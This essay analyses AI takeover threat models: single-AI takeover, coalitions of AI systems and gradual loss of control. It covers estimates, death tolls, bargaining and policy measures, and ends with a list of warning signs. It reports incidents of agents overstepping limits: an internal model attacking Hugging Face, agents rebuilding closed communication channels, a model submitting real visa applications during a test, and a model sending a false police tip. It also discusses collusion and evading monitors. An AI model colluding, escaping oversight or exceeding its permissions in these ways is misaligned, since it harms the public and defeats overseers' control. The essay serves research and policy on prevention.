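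There are signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic says its models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Axios that models are developing faster than humans can anticipate. But both companies have an interest in making their technology look powerful. Besides code, research needs good ideas and computing power for experiments. Other developers can also use AI to write code. If they all speed up equally, they may stay the same number of months apart while the gap between their models' abilities grows. One developer would increase its lead in months only if its AI helped it much more than other developers' AI helped them.

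Comparisons of public models may miss such a lead. The model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, for example, was an internal research model, which outsiders would find hard to compare with a rival's best system. The US order that cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models could widen the gap by making it harder for foreign developers to learn from them. Theft narrows the gap, as in AI 2027, where China steals a copy of Agent-2, one of OpenBrain's earlier systems.

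The record of rapid catching up supports an s above one half, but not as high as 0.9. Nobody has yet observed what happens when AI does most of the research, which is when a lead would matter most. The ranking in the worked example changes at 0.74, which is within this range, so the evidence on competition is too weak to confirm or reverse Barten's order.

### Common mistakes in such estimates

Each imagined story should go into exactly one category before anyone gives it a probability, because a story that fits several categories is easy to count more than once. The race ending of AI 2027 could be listed as a takeover by Agent-5, as a pact between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, and as a result of the arms race between America and China. Someone who gives the story a 4% chance and enters it under all three headings overstates the total risk by 8 percentage points. The debate about oxygen could lead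 to the same mistake. A world in which AI systems negotiate over how much oxygen to leave for humans resembles both Christiano's scenario and Critch's Flash Economy, which is a borderline coalition takeover.

People also multiply probabilities as if they were unrelated. In the worked estimate, the chance that AI systems want to take over (0.2) and the chance that they manage to act together (0.5) probably rise and fall together, because similar training could cause both. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, the systems share a flaw, and the two probabilities are 0.38 and 0.8. In the other, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.2. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.5, but the average of the two products is 0.154, not 0.1. At s = 0.6, this raises the probability of a coalition takeover from 4.2% to about 6.5%.

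Safety measures raise the same problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether alignment techniques fail independently or for shared reasons. If three techniques each fail 10% of the time, all three fail in 0.1% of cases if their failures are independent, but in 10% if they always have the same cause. An estimate of misalignment that multiplies the failure rates could therefore be a hundred times too low.

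Splitting a scenario into many steps can also make it look improbable, especially if people choose a cautious number for each step. The worked estimate splits coalition takeover into three steps after s, but uses a single number for what a dominant AI would do. That number combines several conditions, such as whether the AI is misaligned, whether it decides to act and whether its attempt succeeds. Estimating each one separately might give much less than 20%. A fair comparison should divide both scenarios about equally finely, or at least check the totals against an overall judgement.

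The order of events matters because one catastrophe can prevent another. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a single-AI takeover in the 2030s, and a 50% chance of gradual loss of control by 2060 if no takeover has happened by then. The overall chance of gradual loss of control is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so adding 20% and 50% would overstate the total risk. The number of leading systems can also change over time. Several may be evenly matched for years before one pulls ahead, as in Kokotajlo's slow scenario, so s depends on when a takeover becomes possible.

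Failed attempts can also change the later odds. A failed blitz like the one Otto and SammyDMartin describe might frighten governments into restricting AI, which would make a later coalition less likely. Or governments might deploy many more AI systems for defence, which would give a later coalition more power. The ranking can therefore depend on the period considered. Over the next few years, AI systems will probably hold too few positions of power for a coalition of moderately capable systems to win, so a sudden jump in one system's ability is the more plausible route to a takeover. Over several decades, if no such jump occurs and people keep handing over authority, coalition takeover and gradual loss of control become more likely relative to single-AI takeover.

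## Comparing how bad the outcomes would be

A less likely scenario can matter more than a likelier one if it would do much more harm. Single-AI takeover, coalition takeover and gradual loss of control could each end in human extinction, or leave billions of people alive with no say over the future. The outcomes differ in how many people die, whether humans can recover, who rules afterwards and whether the victors fight each other.

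### Deaths in a takeover

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

Greenblatt considers three ways an AI takeover could cause deaths. AI systems might kill people to seize or keep power. Their industry might later destroy what people need to live, for instance by boiling the oceans or using up the biosphere for energy and materials. They might also actively want to kill people, though he thinks this unlikely.

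Industrial expansion accounts for most of the extinction risk in Greenblatt's estimate. He expects that everyone would die if AI systems held all the power and cared nothing for humans. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the systems would have at least a slight motive to do so. Training might have left them with some concern for people, or another power, such as aliens they meet later, might offer them something in return for sparing humanity. After allowing for impatience, mistakes and competition between AI systems, he puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at about 15%.

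He adds about 4% for systems that want to kill humans and 5% for the struggle over power, which brings the total to roughly 25%. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die anyway. The average share of people killed is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

One reader accepted the structure of this argument but put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. The reader thought that developers who could make an AI value living humans in the right way would probably also have prevented the takeover. With the reader's estimate in place of 85%, the argument implies that most takeovers would end in extinction.

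Some of Greenblatt's reasoning suggests that a coalition would kill more people while seizing power than a single AI would, though he does not estimate the two cases separately. Weaker attackers gain more from killing people who might resist, and the members of a coalition are by definition too weak to win alone. With many rogue systems, at least one is also more likely to benefit from mass deaths, such as those from a pandemic, and failed attempts could kill many people before any succeeded. However, a coalition that relies on human allies has a reason to limit the killing for a while.

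After a coalition of AI systems takes power, competition between its members could be deadly for humans. If several systems are racing to expand their industry, one that slows down to protect humans falls behind the others. A single ruler has no competitors, so it can slow down without falling behind. But a coalition could also agree on a common limit to expansion, so having several rulers does not by itself doom humanity.

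*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which two AI systems take over the internet and many of the world's robots, then announce that they are now the government. More than a few percent of humans, but less than half, side with them and win a world war that kills a large part of humanity. The survivors live pleasantly until the AI systems have built an economy that runs without people. The systems then use the biosphere, including the humans, as fuel and building material. The paper only describes futures in which all or almost all humans die, so this scenario shows how a coalition could cause extinction, but not how likely a coalition would be to do so.

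### Deaths without a seizure of power

Gradual loss of control has the widest range of possible death tolls. Barten argues that it would rarely kill everyone, because some isolated peoples don't need modern technology and simple systems for farming and transport could serve as fallbacks. Research on other catastrophes partly supports him. Rodriguez examined whether the collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to extinction. According to *Population After a Catastrophe*, she concluded that at least some groups of survivors would probably survive the following decades, even if more than 90% of people had died.

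An example with invented numbers shows why scattered survivors are hard to wipe out by accident. Suppose 80 groups survive a disaster and each has a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. If a single cause determines whether they all survive or all die out, the chance is 90%.

If technology broke down, the groups' fates would be largely independent. They would not be independent in a planned campaign against humans, because the attackers could search for survivors. They would also not be independent if the whole planet changed, which is why the reply to Barten about oxygen matters so much. If AI systems decided among themselves how to use air, water and land and ignored human needs, the effects would reach a tribe in the Amazon as surely as a city, even if no one intended anyone's death.

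How bad the outcome would be depends largely on what the AI systems are trying to achieve. Clarke and Martin, who compared several takeover scenarios, give roughly even odds that the AI systems in part 1 of *What failure looks like* would leave some humans alone. Those systems pursue many detailed measures of how people are doing, such as reported life satisfaction, and it would be hard to kill everyone without making those measures much worse. The systems in Critch's Production Web maximise only output, and Clarke and Martin see extinction as the only likely outcome there. A reader of Barten's post imagined an intermediate case in which society measures the number of living humans and keeps it above a minimum, but living conditions are bad.

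### Recovering from defeat

Survival makes recovery possible but doesn't ensure it. After an ordinary collapse, survivors can rebuild because nobody is stopping them. Barten recalls the futurist Anders Sandberg remarking that hunter-gatherer societies are probably unstable, which suggests that even survivors without technology would not stay that way forever. *Population After a Catastrophe*, however, argues that near-extinction could make humanity less resilient and lock in bad values. After an AI takeover, humans would also have to remove the AIs in power or outlast them.

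Outlasting whoever took power would be difficult in any of the three scenarios. Human dictatorships often weaken when the dictator dies, but an AI system does not age and can keep backup copies. The best hope after a coalition takeover is that the members turn against each other, whereas a single AI with a decisive advantage has no partners who might change sides.

Research on human rulers suggests that this could take a long time. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models rulers who cannot make binding promises to each other. In this model, a ruling coalition lasts only if it can defeat any rival coalition and no group within it could break away and rule without the rest.

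Suppose two AI systems rule together, one with a power of 5 and the other with 4. The stronger one can remove the weaker, so the partnership won't last. If a third system with a power of 3 joins them, any two can defeat the third. But the weaker of those two would then be left with a stronger partner and would expect to be removed next, so it refuses to take part. All three stay together without trusting each other. For this reason, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, expect juntas of three to be more common than juntas of two.

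Humans who disabled one of the three systems might therefore set the other two against each other. But the model also suggests that a coalition can be stable even if its members have opposed goals. In related work, Acemoglu and colleagues find that such coalitions tend to shrink to one ruler when their members are short-sighted, which long-lived AI systems might not be. If two AI systems can make binding promises, or merge as Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 do in AI 2027, they might not need a third member to avoid conflict.

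The colonisation of Africa is a partial precedent. European powers that had fought each other for centuries divided most of the continent without fighting each other over it. Ethiopia escaped, partly because its emperor, Menelik II, could buy rifles from several competing European countries before he defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896. He also had a large army and goods to trade. Humans would likewise need something to offer a rival AI system, and their bargaining power would shrink as machines took over the remaining human work.

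Gradual loss of control leaves the most time for correction. Barten points out that an AI system has to pass through development, testing, sale and regulation before it holds an important position, and people can intervene at each stage. Handing over decisions is not yet permanent disempowerment, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the term, if people can still replace the systems and have institutions that can revise the arrangement.

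*Gradual Disempowerment* nevertheless describes the process as effectively irreversible. Warning signs may come late, because in the paper's simplified model of automation, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Workers may therefore see little reason to resist in the early stages. Later they can no longer rely on revolt as a last resort, because a state with advanced AI can predict unrest and stop it early. Governments that treated their people terribly have collapsed in the past partly because they still needed those people, and a state run by AI might not need them.

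The chance of recovering from a coalition takeover falls between the chances in the other two scenarios. A visible seizure of power makes it clear that something has gone wrong, which gives people a reason to unite that they may lack during a slow decline. But they would have to act while the coalition still needed human workers or its members still distrusted each other.

### Bargaining for human survival

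If at least one member cared about humans, a coalition could treat them better than a single AI would. On Greenblatt's figures, keeping humans alive would take so few resources that even a junior partner could provide them. If it took one billionth of the coalition's resources, a member holding 1% of them would have to give up about a ten-millionth of its share. The other members would still have to agree to leave humans alone, but they would lose very little by agreeing. A coalition of copies would offer no such advantage over a single AI, because its members would probably all care about humans or all be indifferent.

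Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any member of such a coalition would care about humans in the right way. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that if one AI in ten were good, the good ones might strike a deal that gave humanity a tenth of the universe. But they think even one in ten is far out of reach, because developers grow AI systems by training and cannot choose the systems' goals precisely. They argue that a thousand systems with slightly different strange goals would be no better for humans than one such system.

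Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a good outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind healthy, free people who flourish permanently, while Greenblatt asks only whether people stay alive. An AI with a distorted concern for humans might keep them alive in a shelter on a ruined Earth. That would lower the death toll, but humans would still have permanently lost control of their future.

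### What human allies would gain and lose

Humans inside the coalition are the most likely to bargain successfully. They might receive money, protection during the fighting and a position in the new order, but they can't enforce these terms once the coalition has won.

Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, argues that a human who uses AI to stage a coup has a similar weakness. The plotter can't easily use other people to keep the AI systems in check, because most people oppose the plot. Misaligned systems might leave the plotter in office for a time only because this is convenient in international politics. Human members of an AI-led coalition would be at least as vulnerable, since they never controlled the systems.

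The model of three rulers shows when human allies would be safe. If a group of humans with a power of 3 replaces the weakest AI system, the two remaining AI systems, with powers of 5 and 4, need the humans to keep the peace between them. If human power falls below 1, the strongest system is stronger than the other two members combined and can remove both. The weaker AI system therefore has a selfish reason to keep its human partners strong. But if another AI system joins and takes over the humans' role, the humans become dispensable.

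AI systems might still keep their promises, because they would give up little by doing so. Greenblatt's estimate excludes this possibility because he doesn't count it as a takeover if AI systems gain power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deal. His figures are therefore too pessimistic for a coalition that honours its bargains. Even then, the bargain might cover only the AI systems' human allies and their families. People who had resisted could fare much worse, which gives people a strong reason to join the AI systems while the outcome is uncertain.

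People outside the coalition would have no such protection under any of the AI rulers considered here. After a gradual loss of control, they might not know who ruled. *Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich and still vote but no longer have much influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. It compares people in the worse case to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

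### Wars and threats between the victors

Unlike a single AI ruler, the members of a coalition might fight each other over land, energy or space once they no longer share an enemy. The danger is greatest when one member is growing faster than the others, because a member that expects to fall behind may prefer to attack while it is still strong. Humans could die in such a war even if they had no part in the dispute.

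The coalition's members could avoid some wars by simulating them. If they all trusted the simulation, they could divide the disputed resources according to its result instead of fighting. But a member that did badly in the simulation would still have to accept the result.

Gradual loss of control could also lead to war. In another story by Critch and Tsimerman, governments program their drone fleets to strike back whenever a rival crosses a red line. Each strike crosses another red line, and leaders don't want to look weak by backing down. The war spreads worldwide and kills almost everyone, and the machines can keep fighting as the people they were defending die out.

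Threats between AI systems could have worse consequences than war. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, studies these threats in its agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* to help prevent s-risks, which are events that cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. It thinks threats against altruistic values, made by powerful AI agents or by humans with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

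A coalition member that partly cares about humans could save humanity, but it could also expose humanity to threats, because a threat works only against someone who cares about what is threatened. A rival can demand resources from the friendly member by threatening to hurt humans. If the friendly member refuses, the rival may carry out the threat so that others will believe the next one. Both sides may also rush to commit themselves first, one to punishing any refusal and the other to refusing every demand, and end up with an outcome that neither wanted.

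A commenter on the agenda saw few other plausible routes to such suffering. An AI indifferent to humans has no use for their pain and would more likely let them die out, but in a conflict it could have a use for that pain. This is the clearest way a coalition takeover could be worse than a single-AI takeover, although a single ruling AI might one day face similar threats from aliens.

### Four comparisons and their support

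History and population research provide some support for two comparisons in the table, that scattered groups are hard to wipe out by accident and that ruling coalitions sometimes last and sometimes split. All the claims about how victorious AI systems would behave rest on argument alone.

| Question | Single-AI takeover | Coalition takeover | Gradual loss of control | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
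| How many people die? | Perhaps half on average, possibly everyone | Probably more during the seizure, unclear afterwards | Anywhere from few to everyone | Guesses, plus research on survivors of other catastrophes |
| Can humans recover? | Hardly, once it has won | Perhaps, if they act early and the members fall out | There is most time, but the warning may come late | Argument, plus partial precedents among human rulers |
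| Who rules? | One AI | Several AIs, perhaps with human allies for a time | Officially humans, in practice systems run by AI | Mostly the definitions, but the fate of allies is argument |
| Do the victors fight? | No | Possibly, and they may threaten humans | Possibly, through rival companies and armies | Argument, based on theories of human conflict |

### When the less likely scenario matters more

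Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. In the earlier worked estimate, a single-AI takeover had a probability of 8% and a coalition takeover 4.2%. Suppose that a single AI would kill 40% of people on average and a coalition 80%. These numbers are invented too. The expected share of humanity killed is then

single AI: 0.08 × 0.40 = 3.2%

coalition: 0.042 × 0.80 = 3.4%

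The coalition has the larger expected loss, although it is only about half as likely to take over as a single AI. This is true only if a coalition takeover would be much more severe. If a single AI killed 50% of people, which is Greenblatt's average for any AI takeover, a coalition would have to kill more than 95% for its expected loss to be larger.

The ranking also depends on what one values. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's control over its long-term future would lose most of what matters to them in any permanent takeover, so they would consider the three scenarios about equally bad and rank them by probability. Greenblatt similarly thinks that moderate disagreements about the death toll should rarely change what people do. Someone who considers extreme suffering worse than extinction may rank the scenarios differently. Suffering has no upper limit comparable to a 100% death toll,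 so even a small chance that rival AI systems would torture people to extort each other could make coalition takeover the worst of the three.

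## Choosing measures and telling whether they work

Barten argues that if a coalition gets its strength from the positions its members hold, and each AI system is too weak to take over alone, the danger arises only after people have deployed many such systems. Governments can then regulate AI as they regulate most technology, by watching how people use it and restricting the uses that turn out to be dangerous. Single-AI takeover may leave no time for this, because a strong enough system could attack soon after training. Barten therefore thinks preventing it requires action before or during training.

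Under the rules he has in mind, a model could do office work with little regulation but be banned from serving as a chief executive or head of state. He thinks such rules often make alignment unnecessary. A self-driving car has to drive safely, but it doesn't need a detailed understanding of ethics, and people can switch off a system that misbehaves in a harmless job. He even suggests that better alignment could increase the risk in Christiano's scenario, because people give powerful positions only to systems that seem reliable. It could also increase the risk from a coalition if some of these systems were only pretending to be reliable.

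### Rules on use and rules on training

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows a gap in this reasoning. An unreleased model carried out most of the attack, so rules on commercial use would not have applied. AI systems can also gain important positions inside a laboratory, writing code and checking other models, before any customer buys them. Rules on use can cover these cases only if they count a laboratory's own use of its models as deployment.

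Lawmakers don't always do so. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, covers systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill therefore might not have covered the attack Lieu cites to support it.

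Competition is a harder problem for Barten's approach. A company or army that keeps humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and outsiders can hardly tell who is making the decisions. Inspectors can find the huge data centre needed to train a leading model, but a general who follows an AI's advice looks much like one who ignores it. Rules on use are therefore probably harder to enforce than rules on training, although they are easier to write because lawmakers can see what the technology does.

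Barten finds hope in talks between the United States and China about keeping AI away from nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. However, each country gives up little by promising this, since neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. They would give up much more by promising to keep AI from choosing targets or running supply lines.

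Rules on use also don't change correlated motives, which come largely from training, so they can keep a coalition weak without making its members less willing to join. Barten is right that coalition takeover leaves more room for regulation after training than single-AI takeover does, but it would be a mistake to leave everything until then.

### Keeping AI out of commanding positions

Nobody can judge a measure by waiting to see whether a takeover happens. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by learning from similar but safer situations. Measures against a coalition need to be tested in such situations, and each measure needs some visible sign that it is failing.

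Keeping AI out of commanding positions lowers *a*, the share of all power that AI systems hold. In the earlier model, a coalition that strikes by surprise needs a third of all power, so it cannot win while *a* is below one third. If the law reserves positions with half of all power for humans, and AI systems hold the rest, the coalition needs about 67% of AI power. But if officials with a quarter of the reserved power approve whatever an AI recommends, AI systems effectively hold 62.5% of all power, and the coalition needs only about 53% of AI power.

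The law could thus stay the same while giving less protection. Counting how often officials reject an AI's advice wouldn't reveal this, because they may be right to accept nearly all of it when it is nearly always correct. A better test is to occasionally insert a bad recommendation and see whether anyone stops it.

Banning some uses of AI slows decisions, reduces profits and, in a war, might lead to defeat. These drawbacks will grow as AI improves, so a ban that seems easy to accept today may come under heavy pressure later. It would help to pass such bans before anyone depends on the uses they forbid.

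### Fewer AI guards and fewer channels

Carlsmith suggests preventing a collective advantage by relying less on AI guards and by making coordination harder. Each measure has its own drawbacks and signs of failure.

Relying less on AI guards leaves fewer AIs that could join a coalition, but it may also weaken the defence against a single powerful AI. An organisation could find out how much it depends on its AI guards by suspending them during a mock attack on an isolated copy of its network. If the human staff and simpler tools could not handle the attack, the organisation would be relying on the guards' loyalty, whatever its policy.

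US government agencies already advise developers to limit coordination between AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written by the standards agency NIST and two security agencies, recommends limiting communication between agents to intended channels so that they cannot coordinate without authorisation. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. The advice is voluntary and mainly concerns training and testing, although companies that deploy agents may also use it.

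Business professor Tom Davenport (2026) goes further in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, proposing to outlaw large swarms of agents because he thinks humans can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten at a time. This would rule out useful work, such as an example Davenport mentions in which OpenAI had recently set about 10,000 agents to work on a mathematical problem. A ban on deliberate swarms would also not have covered the July incident, since OpenAI meant those agents to work separately. A limit on how many agents can reach the same service would have been more relevant.

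If agents keep building new communication channels after humans close the old ones, as they did in July, the restrictions are failing. But a lack of communication doesn't show that the restrictions are working, because AI systems may seek power at about the same time without communicating.

Carlsmith also suggests comparing AI systems with groups of people who could probably seize power if they all acted together, such as a country's soldiers. He recommends asking how much of our confidence that they won't depends on their good intentions, how much depends on other factors, and whether those factors would apply to AI. Soldiers have families among the civilians, expect to live under whatever government follows, and can't be sure what their comrades will do. Family ties and the prospect of living under a new government give AI systems little reason for restraint, and copies of the same model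 may be able to tell what the others will do.

### Models of different origin

Using unrelated models makes it less likely that one hidden flaw will turn most AI systems against humans, but it also gives inspectors more models to examine. An example with invented numbers shows how these effects work against each other.

Suppose each model has a 10% chance of being misaligned. A government that uses a single model can examine it thoroughly and would catch misalignment 90% of the time, so the model has a 1% chance of being misaligned and going undetected. With ten models and the same budget, the government can examine each only briefly and would catch misalignment 30% of the time, so each model has a 7% chance of being misaligned and going undetected.

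| | One model | Ten independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one misaligned model gets through | 1% | 52% |
| Chance that misaligned models make up at least six tenths of the total | 1% | 0.002% |

As in the earlier ten-model example, using a variety of models is safer only if no single model could take over alone. The advantage also depends heavily on the models' flaws being independent. If there were a 2% chance that all ten shared a flaw that the brief examinations missed, a coalition among them would be more likely than the single, carefully examined model turning against humans.

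The shared failures that Dung and Mai examine matter here too. If a government buys models from ten developers that use the same safety technique, all ten could have the same weakness. The government may also be getting fewer than ten models, because products from different contractors can run on the same one.

Buyers could ask suppliers which model a product uses and who trained it, and then compare the models' mistakes on the same tests. If the models fail together more often than they would by chance, the buyer has less variety than it expected. This is only a partial check, because models can make different mistakes in ordinary work and still share a hidden goal.

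### Reports and investigations

Incident reports give humans more time to respond and help them find out which other measures are failing. They do not directly make AI systems weaker or less willing to cooperate with each other.

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. During a test, one of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Nobody had hacked the model or told it to do this, so the case does not fit the usual definition of a cybersecurity incident well.

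NIST's document introduces a separate category for such cases, the control incident, in which one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits their operator set. An event can count as a control incident even if no outsider is harmed. The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused by planting instructions. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

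The phrase "one or more" means that a group of agents can be reported as a single incident. Comparing reports from different companies would be better still, because ten companies could each report a small oddity without knowing that the same plan was behind all ten. US agencies have set up channels for companies to share information about incidents and near-misses, so someone could in principle make this comparison.

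Reporting creates legal risks for companies. Hoefer warns that a frank account of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. American aviation has dealt with a similar conflict since the 1970s by having pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and by waiving penalties for many unintentional violations. AI companies might report more openly under such an arrangement, although victims would need a way to get compensation.

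The number of reports is a poor measure of success, since it may rise when agents behave worse or when companies look harder for problems. Delays in detecting and reporting incidents are more informative. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so detection took much longer than notification. A stricter reporting deadline would have changed little, because the time limit starts only once somebody notices the incident.

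Serious incidents need a deeper investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or at least review these investigations. The researchers should find out whether instances colluded, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and which training runs encouraged the behaviour. METR thinks they need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also remove some of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

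The July investigation was limited in scope and access, and fell well short of this. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and developers have reason to worry about exposing trade secrets. But without a full investigation, nobody outside the company can tell whether its remedy fixes the cause or only closes the channel the agents happened to use.

### Governing the places where agents meet

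Well-behaved agents could still lose out to others that ignore the rules. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate this with a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a full catch. If nobody punishes the ten, fewer boats may turn back next time. They conclude that a group of agents can be misaligned even if each agent is aligned, and that people should work as seriously on the conditions under which agents interact as on the agents themselves.

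The essay relies mostly on analogy, but the experiment in which teams of Claude agents gave less ethical advice than single agents supports its main point. Markets and software platforms could, for example, require agents to identify their owners and hold the owners responsible for damage. This would make it less profitable to break rules and harder for one system to recruit others anonymously. It would mainly restrain agents that expect to keep trading, since a coalition about to seize power would have no reason to fear a fine.

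Bariach and Law take their picture of agents without enforceable rules from Thomas Hobbes, who thought people could escape constant conflict only by submitting to a sovereign. This suggests a danger in their own approach, because whoever runs the system that identifies agents and excludes offenders has power over every agent. If an AI runs it, a coalition would have good reason to recruit that AI first, and that AI might become the coalition's leader.

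One can check whether an environment rewards good conduct by comparing the earnings of agents that follow the rules with those of agents that break them. If the rule-breakers consistently do better, more owners will be tempted to use agents like them.

### One developer or many

Governments can make it easier for a few developers to pull ahead, or they can help others catch up. Concentration leaves fewer kinds of AI system that could form a coalition, but makes it more likely that one system will be able to seize power alone. It also doesn't limit the number of copies of each system, and copies of one model made up about 95% of the agents in the July attack.

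In the earlier worked estimate, spreading development lowers the combined risk of takeover. It would raise the risk if the chance that a coalition's members want to take over were 60% instead of 20%, because a coalition would then take over in 21% of the cases where it had the opportunity, compared with 20% for a single AI. The case for many developers is therefore stronger if humans are good at preventing AI systems from wanting or managing to act together.

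Concentrating AI development would also make a human coup easier, because a few people would control the strongest AI. Forethought notes that many measures help against both coups and AI takeover, including checks for secret loyalties, openness about what AI systems can do, monitoring, and security against insiders who might tamper with training. These measures are worth having regardless of how many developers are in the lead.

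Governments often influence the number of competitors for other reasons. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that American lawmakers of both parties want stricter limits on chip sales to China after a scandal involving the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Such limits could lengthen the American lead, which would make a coalition across the two countries less likely but a single dominant system more likely.

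### Rules and commitments in December 2026

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the rules Barten recommends, because many of its duties depend on how people use a system. It requires human oversight in high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, but the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, where commanding positions matter most. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is unusual in listing collusion with other AI systems among the tendencies that can make a model dangerous.

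American states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report certain serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. It also requires them to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which partly closes the gap left by rules on commercial use. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws mainly address what a developer's own models might do, and neither makes anyone responsible for monitoring how different companies' models behave together.

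At the federal level, most commitments are voluntary. In September six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. However, the companies do not share an auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Separate auditors could easily miss cooperation between two companies' systems, although the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

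The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately. Of the American measures, NIST's practices address joint action by AI systems most directly, but developers don't have to follow them. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says these practices call for a risk assessment before each training run, test or deployment.

Several bills would create binding duties. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The act would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue requirement could exclude a powerful new model in its first year,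 or an open model that earns nobody that much.

The American AI Security Act would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for review before release. The reviews would assess whether a model could assist with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. These abilities would matter in a takeover, but the reviews might not show how a model behaves among other agents. A reworked version of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but divided government makes it uncertain which laws will pass and when, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

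Companies have also acted on their own. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, and in September announced a wider pause on training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. This access could help investigators notice a group of agents early, but a company can withdraw it, just as it can end a pause.

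### Warning signs

Signs of coordination are easier to find in how agents act together than in what any one of them writes. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told CBS News (*What is an "AI swarm"*) that a swarm divides work, leaves notes for the next agent and changes its approach when it meets an obstacle. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, by Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, is about propaganda accounts that humans control, but its advice also applies to AI coalitions. Because AI can write a different text for every account, the paper recommends looking for statistically unlikely coordination instead of copied messages.

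Ordinary teamwork can produce some of the same patterns, and a careful coalition would try to avoid them all. Their absence is therefore weak evidence of safety, but any of the following would justify an investigation:

- Agents build a new communication channel after humans have closed the old one.
- Agents from different developers share passwords, computing power or notes without instructions to do so.
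- Agents gather money, access or copies of themselves that would remain useful after their task ends.
- Many agents change their behaviour at the same moment, with no common instruction or event to explain it.
- AI monitors report a planted fault when a human seems responsible, but overlook the same fault when another AI does.
- Officials stop noticing deliberately bad recommendations, or an important service can no longer run for a day without AI.
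- Outsiders keep discovering incidents before the developer does, or developers take longer and longer to notice them.
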